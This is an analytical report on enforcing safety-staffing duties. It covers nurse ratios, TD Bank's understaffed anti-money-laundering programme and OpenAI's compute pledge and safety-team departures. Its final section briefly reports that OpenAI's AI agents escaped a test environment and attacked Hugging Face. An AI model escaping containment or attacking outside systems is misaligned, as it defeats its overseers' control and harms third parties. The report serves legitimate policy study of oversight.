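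A general shortage also doesn't explain why staffing falls every weekend. Grabowski thinks homes could attract more people to weekend shifts by paying more, but he says homes with many Medicaid residents may not be able to afford it. Altarum's *Nursing Home Staffing Shortages and the New Federal Nursing Home Standards* supports his view that money matters. A home's share of Medicaid residents and whether it was run for profit both predicted whether it would meet the federal standards, but whether it was rural did not.

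Higher payments alone may not raise staffing. The study that found a response to payments tied to staffing found no measurable effect from an ordinary rise in rates. This suggests that workers were available at some price and that owners spent unrestricted money on other things. Some of it may have gone to inflated fees or rent paid to companies the owners also control, a practice the industry calls "tunneling". LeadingAge, which represents non-profit homes, condemns the practice but warns that judging a home by the share it spends on care workers' pay would overlook other legitimate costs.

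The evidence for competitive pressure is weaker. Chen and Dillender found that homes in more competitive areas added more staff for inspections, probably because the resulting rating helps them attract residents. For-profit homes and homes in areas with more available workers also made larger increases. The effect of competition supports Amodei's argument about standards, but only for standards that customers can see.

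The politics of the repeal don't fit the earlier two-firm dilemma either. Firms in that dilemma should welcome a rule that binds them all, but the nursing home industry fought one. Government programmes set much of what homes earn, so a home that cuts staff can't use the savings to undercut its neighbour's price, and keeps them instead. A common minimum would have taken those savings from every home without raising what Medicaid pays. It would also have threatened some owners who truly couldn't find enough staff.

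Attorneys general from 18 states have proposed a narrower version that would apply the 3.48-hour minimum only to certain for-profit operators with risky finances and ownership arrangements. This proposal fits the evidence on ownership better than a universal rule and would spare many struggling rural homes. But operators who can move money between related companies might be able to restructure those companies to escape the definition.

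## Hospital nurse ratios in California and Queensland

California has required hospitals to meet minimum nurse-to-patient ratios since 2004. The rule has survived lawsuits from the hospital industry, a severe nursing shortage and a governor's attempt to delay a tighter ratio, but hospitals still break it. The best evidence that such a rule saves lives comes from Queensland, Australia.

### A limit for each type of ward

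Governor Gray Davis signed the law, known as AB 394, in October 1999. The California Nurses Association, the state's main nursing union, had already backed a bill that died in committee, a ballot measure that voters rejected and a bill that the previous governor vetoed (Raja 2023, *How do hospitals respond to input regulation?*).

AB 394, now *Section 1276.4* of the California Health & Safety Code (2019), required the state health department to set "minimum, specific, and numerical" ratios for each type of hospital unit. This gave the department explicit authority to set numbers, which CMS lacked when it wrote the nursing home minimum.

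The first ratios took effect in January 2004. Medical and surgical wards could have at most six patients per nurse, and the limit fell to five a year later. Intensive care units already had a limit of two, set in the 1970s.

*Implications of the California Nurse Staffing Mandate for Other States* (Aiken, Sloane and colleagues, 2010) analysed survey answers from 22,336 hospital nurses in California, New Jersey and Pennsylvania in 2006, when New Jersey and Pennsylvania had no staffing law. The table gives California's limits and the number of patients each nurse had on the last shift.

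| Ward | California's limit per nurse | Average, California | Average, New Jersey | Average, Pennsylvania | California nurses within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 2 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 85% |
| Labour and delivery | 3 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 94% |
| Children | 4 | 3.6 | 4.6 | 4.4 | 85% |
| Medical and surgical | 5 | 4.8 | 6.8 | 6.5 | 88% |
| Heart monitoring | 5 | 4.5 | 5.9 | 5.7 | 93% |
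| Cancer | 5 | 4.6 | 6.3 | 5.7 | 90% |
| Psychiatric | 6 | 5.7 | 7.0 | 7.9 | 81% |

On medical and surgical wards, only 19% of nurses in New Jersey and 33% in Pennsylvania had five patients or fewer.

The union National Nurses United explains in *What does the California ratios law actually require?* that the ratios apply "at all times", including meals and breaks, and that hospitals can't average them. A medical ward with 30 patients needs six nurses. If one goes to lunch, the other five have six patients each, which breaks the rule unless a relief nurse steps in. Half-hour meals for all six nurses take three hours of cover on every shift. In the 2006 survey, 35% of California's nurses said their hospital had increased relief cover since the law, and 14% said it had reduced it.

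### A delay of ten weeks instead of three years

In November 2004, Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger's administration issued an emergency order to postpone the limit of five patients per nurse until January 2008. The administration argued that the tighter ratio would worsen the nursing shortage and force hospitals to close. The California Nurses Association sued in December.

Judge Judy Holzer Hersher ruled the suspension illegal in March 2005. She found that the governor had declared a healthcare emergency arbitrarily and on flimsy evidence, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nurses' Win on Staffing Affirmed* (2005). The new limit took effect on 14 March, about ten weeks late, according to California Healthline's *Sacramento Superior Court Judge Signs Decision To Bar Delay of Implementation*.

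The administration issued a second, similar order that March and asked an appeals court for a delay, which the court refused in April. The governor dropped the case in November, days after voters defeated his proposals in a special election. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Drops Nurse Ratio Challenge* reports that his fight over the ratios had helped provoke the union campaign against those proposals.

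The judge could intervene because the governor had used emergency powers without the evidence to justify them. If the legislature had changed the law, as Congress did when it barred CMS from enforcing the nursing home minimum, she could not have stopped it. The nurses probably needed their political strength as well as a good legal case to keep the ratio.

### Finding and paying for the nurses

In 2000, before California's nurse ratios took effect, about 20% of the state's hospital positions for registered nurses were vacant. The first ratios came more than four years after the law passed, which left time to train more registered nurses, since training takes between one and four years. Raja reports that the state gained 26 nursing programmes between 2000 and 2007 and that enrolment grew by about 25%, helped by more public funding. The nursing home minimum of 2024 also came with several years'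 notice, but with no new funding.

Raja compared hospitals that fell short of the ratios before the law with hospitals that already met them, using a sample of 212. On medical and surgical wards at the hospitals that had fallen short, the ratios added 58 minutes of nursing per patient per day, and the wage bill per patient day rose by 9%. Nurses' pay made up 80% of these wards' wages, excluding doctors', and 28% of their total costs, so the wage increase would have added roughly 3% to the cost of running a ward.

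These hospitals also cut an average of 16 beds, or 14%. They had been filling only about 56% of their beds, so many of the ones they cut were probably empty. A hospital that is one nurse short on a medical ward can comply by taking five fewer patients, whereas a reactor that stays one operator short has to shut down. A shortage therefore costs the hospital only part of its income, so it has less reason than a reactor's owner to break the rule.

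### Whether patients in California did better

In the California hospitals that Aiken and colleagues studied, each additional patient per nurse was associated with 13% higher odds that a surgical patient would die within 30 days. The increase was 10% in New Jersey and 6% in Pennsylvania. The researchers estimate that 486 fewer of the surgical patients in their data would have died if nurses in those two states had had California's average workload.

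That estimate assumes that the workload caused the deaths, which a survey at one point in time can't establish, as Aiken and colleagues acknowledge. Hospitals with more nurses may be better in other ways too. The survey also has no figures from before 2004, so some of the difference between the states may be older than the law. The researchers cite reports that over half of California's hospitals already met the ratios when the law passed, though Raja finds that most fell short on medical and surgical wards.

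*California's Minimum Nurse Staffing Legislation* (Mark and colleagues, 2013) used a stronger design, comparing changes in California between 2000 and 2006 with changes in 12 states that had no ratios. This cancels out differences between the states that stayed the same over the period. Staffing rose significantly more in California, with few exceptions. Deaths among patients who developed complications fell more in some California hospitals, but infections caused by medical care rose more in some. Respiratory failure and sepsis after surgery did not change significantly. Hospitals with more nurses may have noticed and recorded more infections, but these results give only weak support to the claim that the ratios made patients safer.

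Raja followed heart attack patients until 2008. At the hospitals that had to add nurses, their stays became 5% shorter, and they were no more likely to return within 30 days. This suggests that they recovered faster and weren't sent home too early. The reduction grew from 2.6% in the first year to 6.9% after three years, so earlier studies may have ended too soon to detect it.

Raja found no effect on deaths in hospital. One explanation is that such deaths are far more likely in intensive care, where the limit of two patients per nurse was already decades old. Intensive care also provides a check on the method, because any cause of the changes other than the new ratios would probably have affected those units too. Raja found no significant effect there on most measures.

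### The Queensland hospitals

In July 2016 Queensland began requiring adult medical and surgical wards in 27 public hospitals to average at least one nurse to four patients on morning and afternoon shifts and one to seven at night. *Effects of nurse-to-patient ratio legislation on nurse staffing and patient mortality* (McHugh, Aiken and colleagues, 2021) compared these hospitals with 28 others that treated similar patients but had no required ratios. The study used records of about 490,000 patients from before the rule and two years after it.

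| Change after two years | 27 hospitals with ratios | 28 hospitals without |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of death within 30 days | Down 11% | Up 7%, not statistically significant |
| Odds of readmission within 7 days | No change | Up 6% |
| Length of stay | Down, by 5% more than in the other group | Down |

The odds of death fell by 7% in hospitals that reduced workloads by one patient per nurse, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 14%. The researchers estimated that shorter stays and fewer readmissions saved more than twice the cost of the extra nurses. *RN4CAST Australia* (2021), a presentation of the results by Aiken, McHugh and colleagues, estimates that the ratios avoided 145 deaths and 29,222 days in hospital. Nearly all the savings came from the avoided hospital days, according to ANMJ's *Nurse-to-patient ratios have saved lives in Queensland*. Hospitals may fill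 the freed beds with other patients, so government spending did not necessarily fall.

Comparing two groups before and after a rule gives much stronger evidence of causation than a single survey. But the hospitals weren't randomly assigned to the groups, and with data from only two points in time, the researchers couldn't check whether the groups were already diverging before the rule. The staffing figures come from surveys that about 30% of nurses answered, and only 36 of the 55 hospitals had enough replies for a reliable estimate. Queensland Health, the department that introduced the ratios, helped pay for the study.

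Even with those weaknesses, this is better evidence on deaths than there is for California. But Queensland is a poor test of competitive pressure because these hospitals are public and have less to gain than private firms from undercutting their neighbours. California's rule covers private hospitals that compete for patients and nurses. Managers know that rival hospitals in the state have the same limits, and they can't escape those limits the way a shipowner can by changing flags, because their patients live nearby.

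### Nurses who count and report

A nurse with six patients on a medical ward knows that the hospital is breaking the rule without seeing a roster or a payroll. Colleagues or a visiting inspector can confirm it. A ship's officer who is short of rest, by contrast, has to rely on records that he may have falsified himself.

Nurses also have more reason than seafarers to report breaches. A breach adds to their work, and their unions encouraged them to report it to the state health department, which could cite the hospital. In 2000 only about 1% of registered nurses in the United States were unemployed, so a nurse who lost a job over a complaint could expect to find another. A later section discusses the protection that employees at AI developers would need.

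Reporting still seems to miss most breaches. Raja cites one count of 634 breaches reported between 2008 and 2017, or about 63 a year. California had 357 hospitals with medical and surgical wards in 2000, so that is roughly one report per hospital every six years. Yet 12% of the state's medical and surgical nurses had more than five patients on their last shift in 2006. Some may have worked at the 38 rural hospitals that had waivers, but those are small and probably explain little of the gap.

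Most breaches may have been brief, since only seven of the 212 hospitals in Raja's sample fell short of the ratio on average over 2006. But a hospital can meet the ratio on average over a year and still breach it on many nights, and the law doesn't let hospitals comply by averaging.

### Sixteen years without a set fine

Until 2020 California had no specific fine for breaking a ratio, and penalised a hospital only if the breach put patients in "immediate jeopardy". Raja suggests that hospitals mostly complied because public citations would hurt their reputations. But in *Patients Can't Wait*, the union SEIU 121RN claims that profit-driven hospital companies cut staffing severely when enforcement was weak. Its members gave legislators examples from their own wards, and in 2019 the state passed SB 227, which introduced specific fines, over the hospitals' opposition.

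SB 227 introduced unannounced inspections, as well as fines of $15,000 for a first violation and $30,000 for later ones within three years, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Adds Penalties to Nurse Staffing Levels Law* (2019). But the California Department of Public Health told hospitals in *AFL 20-04* that several violations found in the same inspection counted as one.

Suppose a ward runs one nurse short around the clock for 30 days, and a nurse costs $100 an hour. The hospital saves $72,000. If an inspector then found the whole month's violations, the fine would be $15,000, and the hospital would still be $57,000 better off.

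A second law, SB 596, closed this gap in January 2026 by making each day a separate violation, so a night shift that breaks the ratio before and after midnight counts as two. The same month could now cost $885,000, and a hospital that considered only the money would comply if the chance of detection were above about 8%.

Hospitals can still avoid a fine if the shortage was unpredictable and beyond their control, they acted promptly, and they had already called in all their on-call nurses and used the charge nurse, who supervises the shift. Phoning nurses who aren't scheduled to be on call doesn't meet the last condition, according to the California Department of Public Health's *AFL 26-04* (2026). To use this defence, a hospital therefore has to schedule on-call nurses in advance.

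The California Hospital Association objected in *Key Messages* (2019) that SB 227 would punish hospitals that fell short of the required nurse ratios "even for a moment". It also complained that hospitals would have to exhaust the on-call list before using a nurse already in the building. The second complaint is reasonable, since the nurse in the building could reach the patients sooner.

The COVID-19 pandemic began soon after the new fines took effect. California let hospitals exceed the ratios under temporary waivers, which have since ended. Capital & Main, a California news site, notes that the ratios have hardly changed since the state introduced them.

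### Support staff and cheaper nurses

In nursing homes, minimums led some owners to cut staff whose hours didn't count toward them. California's hospitals may have done the same. In the 2006 survey, 27% of nurses reported fewer support workers, such as cleaners and ward clerks, since the law, while 7% reported more. For unlicensed staff, who help with patients' basic care, 34% reported a decrease and 10% an increase.

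However, Raja found little sign in hospitals' own financial reports that they cut other staff to pay for nurses. A national study covering 2003 to 2018, described by Route Fifty (2021), found that the number of nursing assistants in California rose. National Nurses United says the California Nurses Association fought off several hospitals' attempts to cut such staff in the first year, so the unions may have limited this substitution.

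Hospitals could also save money by using licensed vocational nurses, who have about a year's training and lower pay, for up to half the nurses in the ratio. Raja found that in hospitals that had been short of staff, registered nurses' time rose by 39 minutes per patient day and vocational nurses' time by about 22. The registered nurses at these hospitals also appear to have been younger on average. The ratios therefore added somewhat less experience than one would expect from the headcount alone.

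### Patient need instead of a ratio

Opponents of ratios argue that patients' needs should determine staffing. Five patients who are ready to go home may need less care than three who could deteriorate suddenly. Setting a different ratio for each type of ward accounts for some of these differences, but every patient on a medical ward still counts the same.

California had already tried staffing by need. From 1996 it required hospitals to submit plans that matched staff to the severity of their patients' conditions. Each hospital wrote its own plan, so it could comply by writing an undemanding one, much as an AI developer can make modest promises in its safety framework. Raja cites evidence that the plans did little to constrain staffing.

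Minimum ratios can be combined with workload planning. Queensland's hospitals already used a planning tool to match staff to workload, and the ratio only sets the minimum. A ward with unusually sick patients should therefore have more nurses than the ratio requires, but a manager under pressure to save money can't use the tool to justify fewer.

AB 394 also required nurse ratios for acute psychiatric hospitals, but California didn't set them until 2026, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). For more than 20 years, nurses at these hospitals who thought their ward was understaffed had no state ratio to show that the hospital was breaking the law.

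## TD Bank: a duty of adequate staffing without a number

Federal law requires US banks to run an adequate anti-money-laundering programme but doesn't say how many people that takes, much as the EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" resources at AI developers. Anti-money-laundering staff therefore have no ratio to cite either. In October 2024 TD Bank, the tenth largest bank in the United States, pleaded guilty to a conspiracy charge that included failing to maintain an adequate programme. Its records show how a company under such a duty can understaff a safety function for years, even as regulators repeatedly find fault with that function.

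### What the law asks of a bank

The Bank Secrecy Act requires each bank to have an anti-money-laundering programme with five elements. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* lists these as internal controls, a person responsible for daily compliance, staff training, independent audits and checks on customers. Banks must also report suspicious activity and cash transactions above $10,000. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) examines national banks, and the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) enforces the act.

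FinCEN has told banks to provide "appropriate support staff" for their level of risk. According to its *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024), a bank's board must give the compliance officer authority, independence and resources, since appointing one isn't enough. Examiners have to judge whether the board has done so.

A large bank can't have people read every transaction, so software raises an alert when a transaction matches one of a set of rules, called scenarios. An analyst decides whether the alert needs investigation. The number of analysts a bank needs therefore depends on how many alerts its scenarios produce, and the bank chooses the scenarios.

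### A flat budget for a growing bank

TD's executives expected every department to keep its costs the same from year to year, a policy they called the "flat cost paradigm". The bank spent less on its US anti-money-laundering programme in 2021 than in 2018, while its profits rose about 26%. If the programme's workload had grown as fast as profits, even a flat budget would have left about a fifth less money for each unit of work.

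Managers had personal reasons to accept this. In their self-assessments, the global head of the programme and the US compliance officer both listed keeping costs flat as an accomplishment. The compliance officer also needed the global head's approval for the annual budget and all hiring. In 2019 the global head wrote to a senior executive about the bank's "historical underspend" on compliance, but the US budget barely changed.

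By the tests set out earlier, this looks more like ordinary cost-cutting than a response to rivals, because the policy covered every department. FinCEN also found that TD knowingly spent "an order of magnitude less than its peers", so other banks under the same law could evidently afford to spend more. Competition for customers may still have contributed, because managers dropped some controls on opening accounts partly to protect the "customer experience". Money launderers moved to TD when other banks tightened their controls.

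A shortage of workers doesn't explain much of the understaffing either. The bank nearly doubled its anti-money-laundering staff in the six months to May 2024, while investigations were under way. Rapid hiring doesn't guarantee skilled analysts, but it suggests the bank could have found many more people earlier if it had been willing to pay them.

### How the bank managed its backlogs

In 2016 the head of the US investigations unit reported that it was more than a dozen full-time employees short, but recommended waiting before hiring. By 2018 the programme had a backlog of over 70,000 alerts. When a senior executive questioned the programme's resources in 2019, the global head's reply included looking for ways to "scale back review or investigative rigor".

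Extra staff, overtime and contractors cleared this backlog by 2020, although employees complained that the contractors' work was poor. But as investigators caught up, they requested more account closures, which created another backlog. Until about the summer of 2019, one employee reviewed all requests to close retail accounts. The bank's policy allowed 35 days, but nearly 1,000 requests exceeded that limit in 2018. Between 2018 and 2021, according to the U.S. Department of Justice, closing an account took almost four months on average, and customers whose accounts were awaiting closure moved another $5.16 billion through the bank.

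The bank also reduced the work coming in. In 2020 a short-staffed team told some branches to stop reporting certain customers for up to 60 days unless the customers' behaviour changed. One of these customers was Da Ying Sze, who laundered more than $470 million through TD and gave its employees over $57,000 in gift cards. Some branch staff took the instruction to mean that the bank accepted what he was doing.

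A short queue is therefore weak evidence of adequate staffing if the firm controls what enters it. An AI developer could clear a backlog by making its monitoring software less sensitive, and the same team would then appear large enough.

### Transactions that nobody monitored

From January 2018 to April 2024, TD's software left 92% of transactions unchecked. These made up 74% of transactions by value, a total of $18.3 trillion. They included most cheques and nearly all domestic transfers through the Automated Clearing House, the network that carries payroll and bill payments. Many of these transactions carried little risk, and the three laundering networks in the criminal case together moved about $671 million. But the gap hid how many analysts the bank needed, because unchecked transactions produce no alerts. The investigators' queue was back to normal in 2020 while most transactions still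 went unchecked. When the bank compared the old software with its replacement, it estimated that it would need almost three times as many staff.

Several gaps lasted because the bank postponed fixing them. According to the Justice Department, TD added no new scenarios between 2014 and late 2022 and removed at least nine. FinCEN counts a dozen additions between 2013 and 2015, so the freeze may have begun slightly later. At a budget meeting in August 2019, managers postponed two monitoring projects, which the bank never completed. In 2011, the bank had also switched off scenarios for large cash deposits by businesses, intending to recalibrate them, and it left them off for 11 years. One of those scenarios would have raised about 161 alerts on a single account that received $122 million in cash from launderers.

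In 2020, TD added Zelle, a service for sending money between individuals, to two existing monitoring scenarios that could hardly ever catch ordinary Zelle activity. The scenarios raised alerts when deposits exceeded $10,000 or transfers exceeded $9,000 within five days, but customers could send only $10,000 through Zelle in 30 days. Managers still cited the scenarios to the OCC as evidence that the bank was monitoring Zelle activity.

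### Why ten years of warnings changed so little

Regulators, auditors and the bank's own staff all raised problems long before the guilty plea.

| Year | Who raised the problem | What they found | What the bank did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | OCC and FinCEN | Failure to report about $900 million in suspicious activity from a fraud, partly because of poor training | Paid $37.5 million |
| 2015 | OCC | High-risk customers received the same monitoring as everyone else | Began a project, shelved it twice and never finished it |
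| 2016 | Head of the investigations unit | More than a dozen employees too few | Kept temporary staff |
| 2018 | OCC | Technology delays lay behind nearly all the programme's open problems | Finished a software upgrade in December 2019, over two years late |
| 2018 | Internal audit | An outdated list of high-risk countries | Approved only changes that would not add alerts |
| 2020 | Internal audit | Scenario reviews outstanding since 2017 | Had still not resolved this a year later |

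The bank could respond to most of these findings by pointing to a plan. In 2017, 2018 and 2019, managers told OCC examiners that new monitoring for high-risk customers was in development, although the global head had put the project on hold in 2017. When the rule requires only adequacy, a bank that is working on a problem can claim to be making progress, so examiners have no obvious date for declaring a violation. A legal deadline for the monitoring would have set one.

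Examiners also depended on what managers told them. The bank's internal reviews recorded that the software covered Automated Clearing House payments, when it covered only the small international share. In 2023, TD executives saw presentations that compared the old and new software and showed large gaps, but they did not notify regulators. FinCEN reports that the bank began to fix the problem only after a regulator learned of it. The OCC had legal access to the bank for the whole period, so access alone was not enough.

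The visible parts of the programme were misleading. TD had written policies and a compliance officer with relevant credentials, and the Justice Department accepts that elements of the programme "appeared adequate on paper". An examiner checking for the five elements could have found something for each.

Finally, the 2013 penalty of $37.5 million was small. If an analyst costs $150,000 a year, it would have paid for 25 analysts for ten years. A manager who expected a similar penalty next time had little financial reason to hire more than that.

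### The penalties and what the bank saved

TD agreed to pay $3.1 billion to settle with four agencies, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2024). Lowenstein Sandler's *TD Bank to Pay Historic $3 Billion Over AML Compliance Violations* (2024) lists $450 million from the OCC and $123.5 million from the Federal Reserve. FinCEN's $1.3 billion penalty was its largest ever against a bank, according to NYU Compliance & Enforcement. The Justice Department's share was more than $1.8 billion. These amounts add up to more than the $3.1 billion total, presumably because the agencies credited some payments against each other.

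Most of the criminal penalty came from a fine of up to $500,000 for each day that a bank lacks a working programme. In *Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco Delivers Remarks Announcing TD Bank's Guilty Plea*, Monaco said the Justice Department had never before sought the daily maximum. It sought the maximum for all 3,591 days from the start of 2014 to the end of October 2023, or about $1.8 billion. The department's *Plea Agreement* (2024) gives a 20% discount for cooperation, which brings this close to the $1.434 billion that TD's US holding company had to pay. As with California's newer hospital fines, charging by the day makes a long violation far more expensive than a short one. But because the department had never used the maximum, TD's managers had little reason to expect it.

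The total comes to about $315 million for each year of the violation, enough for 2,100 analysts at the same assumed cost. The investigations unit was short about a dozen analysts in 2016, who would have cost about $2 million a year. But the bank may still have saved more than it paid. If "an order of magnitude less" means that its peers spent ten times as much, matching them would have cost TD an extra nine times its own compliance budget, which is more than $315 million a year if that budget was above $35 million. This comparison is rough, since some peers may have been larger banks and TD might have met its duty without matching them. It also leaves out the cost of repairing the programme and the other restrictions on the bank.

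### The limit on growth

The OCC's *Consent Order* (2024) caps the combined assets of TD's two US banks at their level on 30 September 2024. The cap remains until the banks comply with the order and the OCC ends it, although the OCC can suspend it temporarily in unusual circumstances. If the banks miss the agreed deadline, the OCC can require them to reduce those assets by up to 7%, and by up to another 7% for each further year of non-compliance. Two full cuts would remove about 13.5% of their assets.

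An article by lawyers in Financial Services Perspectives (2024) suggests that the cap may hurt TD's share price and value more than the penalties. TD Bank had $367 billion in assets and earned about $2.3 billion in 2023. If it would otherwise have grown by 5% a year at the same rate of profit, the cap would cost it about $115 million in the first year and $360 million in the third. On those assumptions, the lost profits would take about seven years to exceed the $3.1 billion in penalties, though the bank would also be smaller than it otherwise would have been when the cap ended.

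The cap differs from a fine mainly in that it costs the bank more with each year of delay, whereas a bank pays a fine once, whether or not it then improves. The cap also takes away the growth that TD had pursued without building a programme to match. The later section on enforcement covers whether AI developers should face limits on growth.

The OCC's order also makes the duty of adequate staffing easier to check without setting a number. Before TD pays a dividend, its board must certify in writing that the bank has assigned appropriate staff to the repairs, and must justify how it has allocated them. The bank must report any backlog to its board in writing and send examiners a copy within ten days. The board must also review staffing levels every year, taking account of new products. These rules make it harder for directors to claim later that they weren't told about a shortage.

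TD must also accept outside monitors, for three years under the plea agreement and four under FinCEN's settlement. The monitors will decide, among other things, whether the new staff are enough. Consultants quoted in American Banker's *How staffing inadequacies are driving AML troubles* warn that staffing reviews under such orders sometimes look at a bank's total assets and ignore its alerts, future products and possible acquisitions. An AI developer would make the same mistake if it sized a monitoring team by the company's revenue instead of by what its models do.

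### How prosecutors judge resources

Under the Justice Department's general guidance, *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs*, prosecutors ask whether a compliance programme is well designed, has enough resources and authority, and works in practice. On resources, they consider whether the company refused requests for staff or money, and why. They also compare what it spends on finding business opportunities with what it spends on detecting risks.

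TD's records make these questions unusually easy to answer. A manager wrote in 2018 that the bank "won't hire" more people for the team, and others recorded cost as a reason for stopping projects. Such documents help prove both that resources were inadequate and that managers knew it. Their knowledge matters because the penalties required a wilful violation, although for civil penalties FinCEN needs to show only reckless disregard or wilful blindness.

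Under this test, managers may learn to keep their requests out of writing, or never make them. FinCEN found that TD's anti-money-laundering managers did not promptly pass requests for more resources to senior executives or the boards. The plea agreement addresses this by requiring the bank to assess regularly what resources its programme needs and then check whether it has provided them. A record of the assessed need would let an outsider see a shortfall even if nobody had complained.

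### Whether a number would have worked better

Defenders of adequacy duties can point out that a fixed minimum might have missed TD's worst failure. If the law had required 500 analysts, the bank could have employed all 500 and still left 92% of its transactions unmonitored. A ratio of analysts to alerts would have been worse, since the bank could have met it by switching off more monitoring scenarios, which would have produced fewer alerts. A duty that grows with risk covers both the staff and the work they are given, and it applies to products, such as Zelle, that did not exist when the legislature wrote it.

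Some of TD's breaches were clear early, at least to people inside the bank, although the usual objection to such a duty is that a breach becomes clear only after the harm. The bank had measured its backlogs, knew the ages of its closure requests and had a 35-day limit for them. That limit was its own policy, so missing it brought no automatic penalty. If the law had set a deadline for reviewing alerts and closing accounts, examiners could have cited the bank in 2018 without first proving how many employees it needed. They would still have needed the broader duty, and a way to test the software, to stop the bank from meeting the deadline by monitoring less.

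## OpenAI's compute pledge and its safety teams, 2023 to 2026

Unlike TD Bank, OpenAI set itself a numerical minimum. In July 2023, it promised a fifth of its computing power, or compute, to research on controlling future AI systems. This is probably the closest any AI developer has come to announcing a numerical safety minimum, although it measures compute instead of people. Safety researchers test their ideas by training and running models, so even a fully staffed team can get little done without enough compute.

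### What OpenAI promised

In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI pledged "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years" to aligning AI systems much smarter than humans. Alignment means making AI systems do what people intend. OpenAI announced the pledge together with a new team to work on the problem, Superalignment, led by its co-founder Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike.

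Leike said that 20% "is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). But the words "to date" limit the promise to a fifth of the compute OpenAI had in mid-2023, however much it acquired later. The South China Morning Post left those words out of its summary, so a reader could easily have concluded that a fifth of all OpenAI's computing would go to safety until 2027.

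The schedule was also unclear. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites a source who said that nobody told the team whether to expect 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and the rest in the fourth.

Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI's chips supplied 100 units of computing in the first year, and that the annual amount then doubled each year to 200, 400 and 800. The company would use 1,500 units over the four years.

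| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total | Share of all computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of everything, as it grows | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 300 | 20% |
| 20% of the first-year level, every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 5.3% |
| 5% of the first-year level, every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 1.3% |
| 1% for three years, then the rest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 20 | 1.3% |

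The top row is hard to reconcile with "to date", but the other three fit OpenAI's wording. If the last row is right, nobody can show before July 2027 that OpenAI broke its promise.

### Refused requests and OpenAI's reply

The team lasted ten months. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left, and OpenAI told the roughly 25 remaining staff that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other work.

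About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. It got a much smaller amount through the ordinary budget, which the company reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for more between budgets, but senior managers routinely turned down the team's requests. The team still published one notable paper, on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but a source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

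These sources were anonymous, and some may have had grievances. But they also had a reason to keep quiet, since OpenAI's exit agreements at the time threatened the vested shares of anyone who criticised the company. (Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he hadn't known about that clause and that OpenAI had never enforced it.) Leike supported their account under his own name, writing that his team was sometimes "struggling for compute". The team therefore probably got far less compute than it expected.

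It is harder to say whether OpenAI broke its promise. At 5% a year, the team would have been due only about 4% of the compute after ten months, so OpenAI could still have been on schedule even if the team had received far less than 20%.

In a letter to US senators later in 2024, OpenAI gave another defence, describing the pledge as covering AI safety over several years and saying it was "always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company". The original announcement partly supports this, because OpenAI had called the new team its "chief basic research bet" and expected "many teams to contribute". But in 2023 the compute was for aligning superintelligence, and OpenAI described its work on the safety of current models as additional. The letter therefore redefined which chips count toward safety, rather than which staff. A chip that filters harmful requests to ChatGPT might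 count toward the 20% under the letter's wording, but would not under the announcement's.

An outsider checking the pledge would need to know how much compute OpenAI had secured in July 2023, how much each team had used since then, and which work counted toward the pledge. A staffing pledge would be somewhat easier to check, since employees appear on a payroll and can say what they work on.

### Four teams in three years

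Superalignment was one of several OpenAI teams that worked on the most severe risks. Some of those teams prepared for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as systems that can do most economically valuable work.

| Team or role | Purpose | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Controlling systems much smarter than humans | OpenAI disbanded it in May 2024 |
| AGI Readiness | Preparing for AGI | Its senior adviser, Miles Brundage, left in October 2024 |
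| Mission Alignment | Continuing some of Superalignment's role | OpenAI disbanded it in February 2026 after 16 months |
| Preparedness | Assessing catastrophic risks from models and designing ways to contain them | Reports that OpenAI disbanded it in July 2026, which the company denies |

The two middle rows are based mainly on *OpenAI 2024-2025* (2026), a history of the company on a personal blog. It calls Mission Alignment the successor to Superalignment. Mission Alignment's leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist". Brundage said that his research would have more impact outside the company.

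The best-known figure for departures comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who quit in April 2024. He told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that the number of people working on AGI safety had fallen from about 30 to about 16 within months. He described the departures as "people sort of individually giving up". John Schulman, another co-founder, was among those who left.

This is one former employee's estimate, and it seems to count departures but not replacements. It also covers only staff concerned with future systems, while other employees worked on the safety of current ones. Kokotajlo also said that some former members of Superalignment had moved to teams where they could continue similar projects. A staffing minimum would have needed to specify whether those people still counted.

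Senior people have also left other parts of OpenAI. TechRadar's *OpenAI data center chief leaves the company as exec exodus continues* cites a count of 13 senior departures in 2026 by 21 August, and the head of data centres was the 14th. OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to keep building data centres, so a leader's exit is weak evidence that the company had stopped valuing that leader's work. Nobody can tell whether safety staff left at a higher rate than other staff without knowing how many people each department employed.

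### The dispute over Preparedness

In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had shut down its Preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after the company's AI agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that senior staff in existing teams took over the work, with separate owners for biological and cyber risks. Nobody appears to have lost a job, and the company described the change as streamlining before a stock market listing.

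OpenAI denied the report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told Constantin's publication, which had not asked for comment before publishing its article. The spokesperson said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The *Financial Times* did not withdraw its report.

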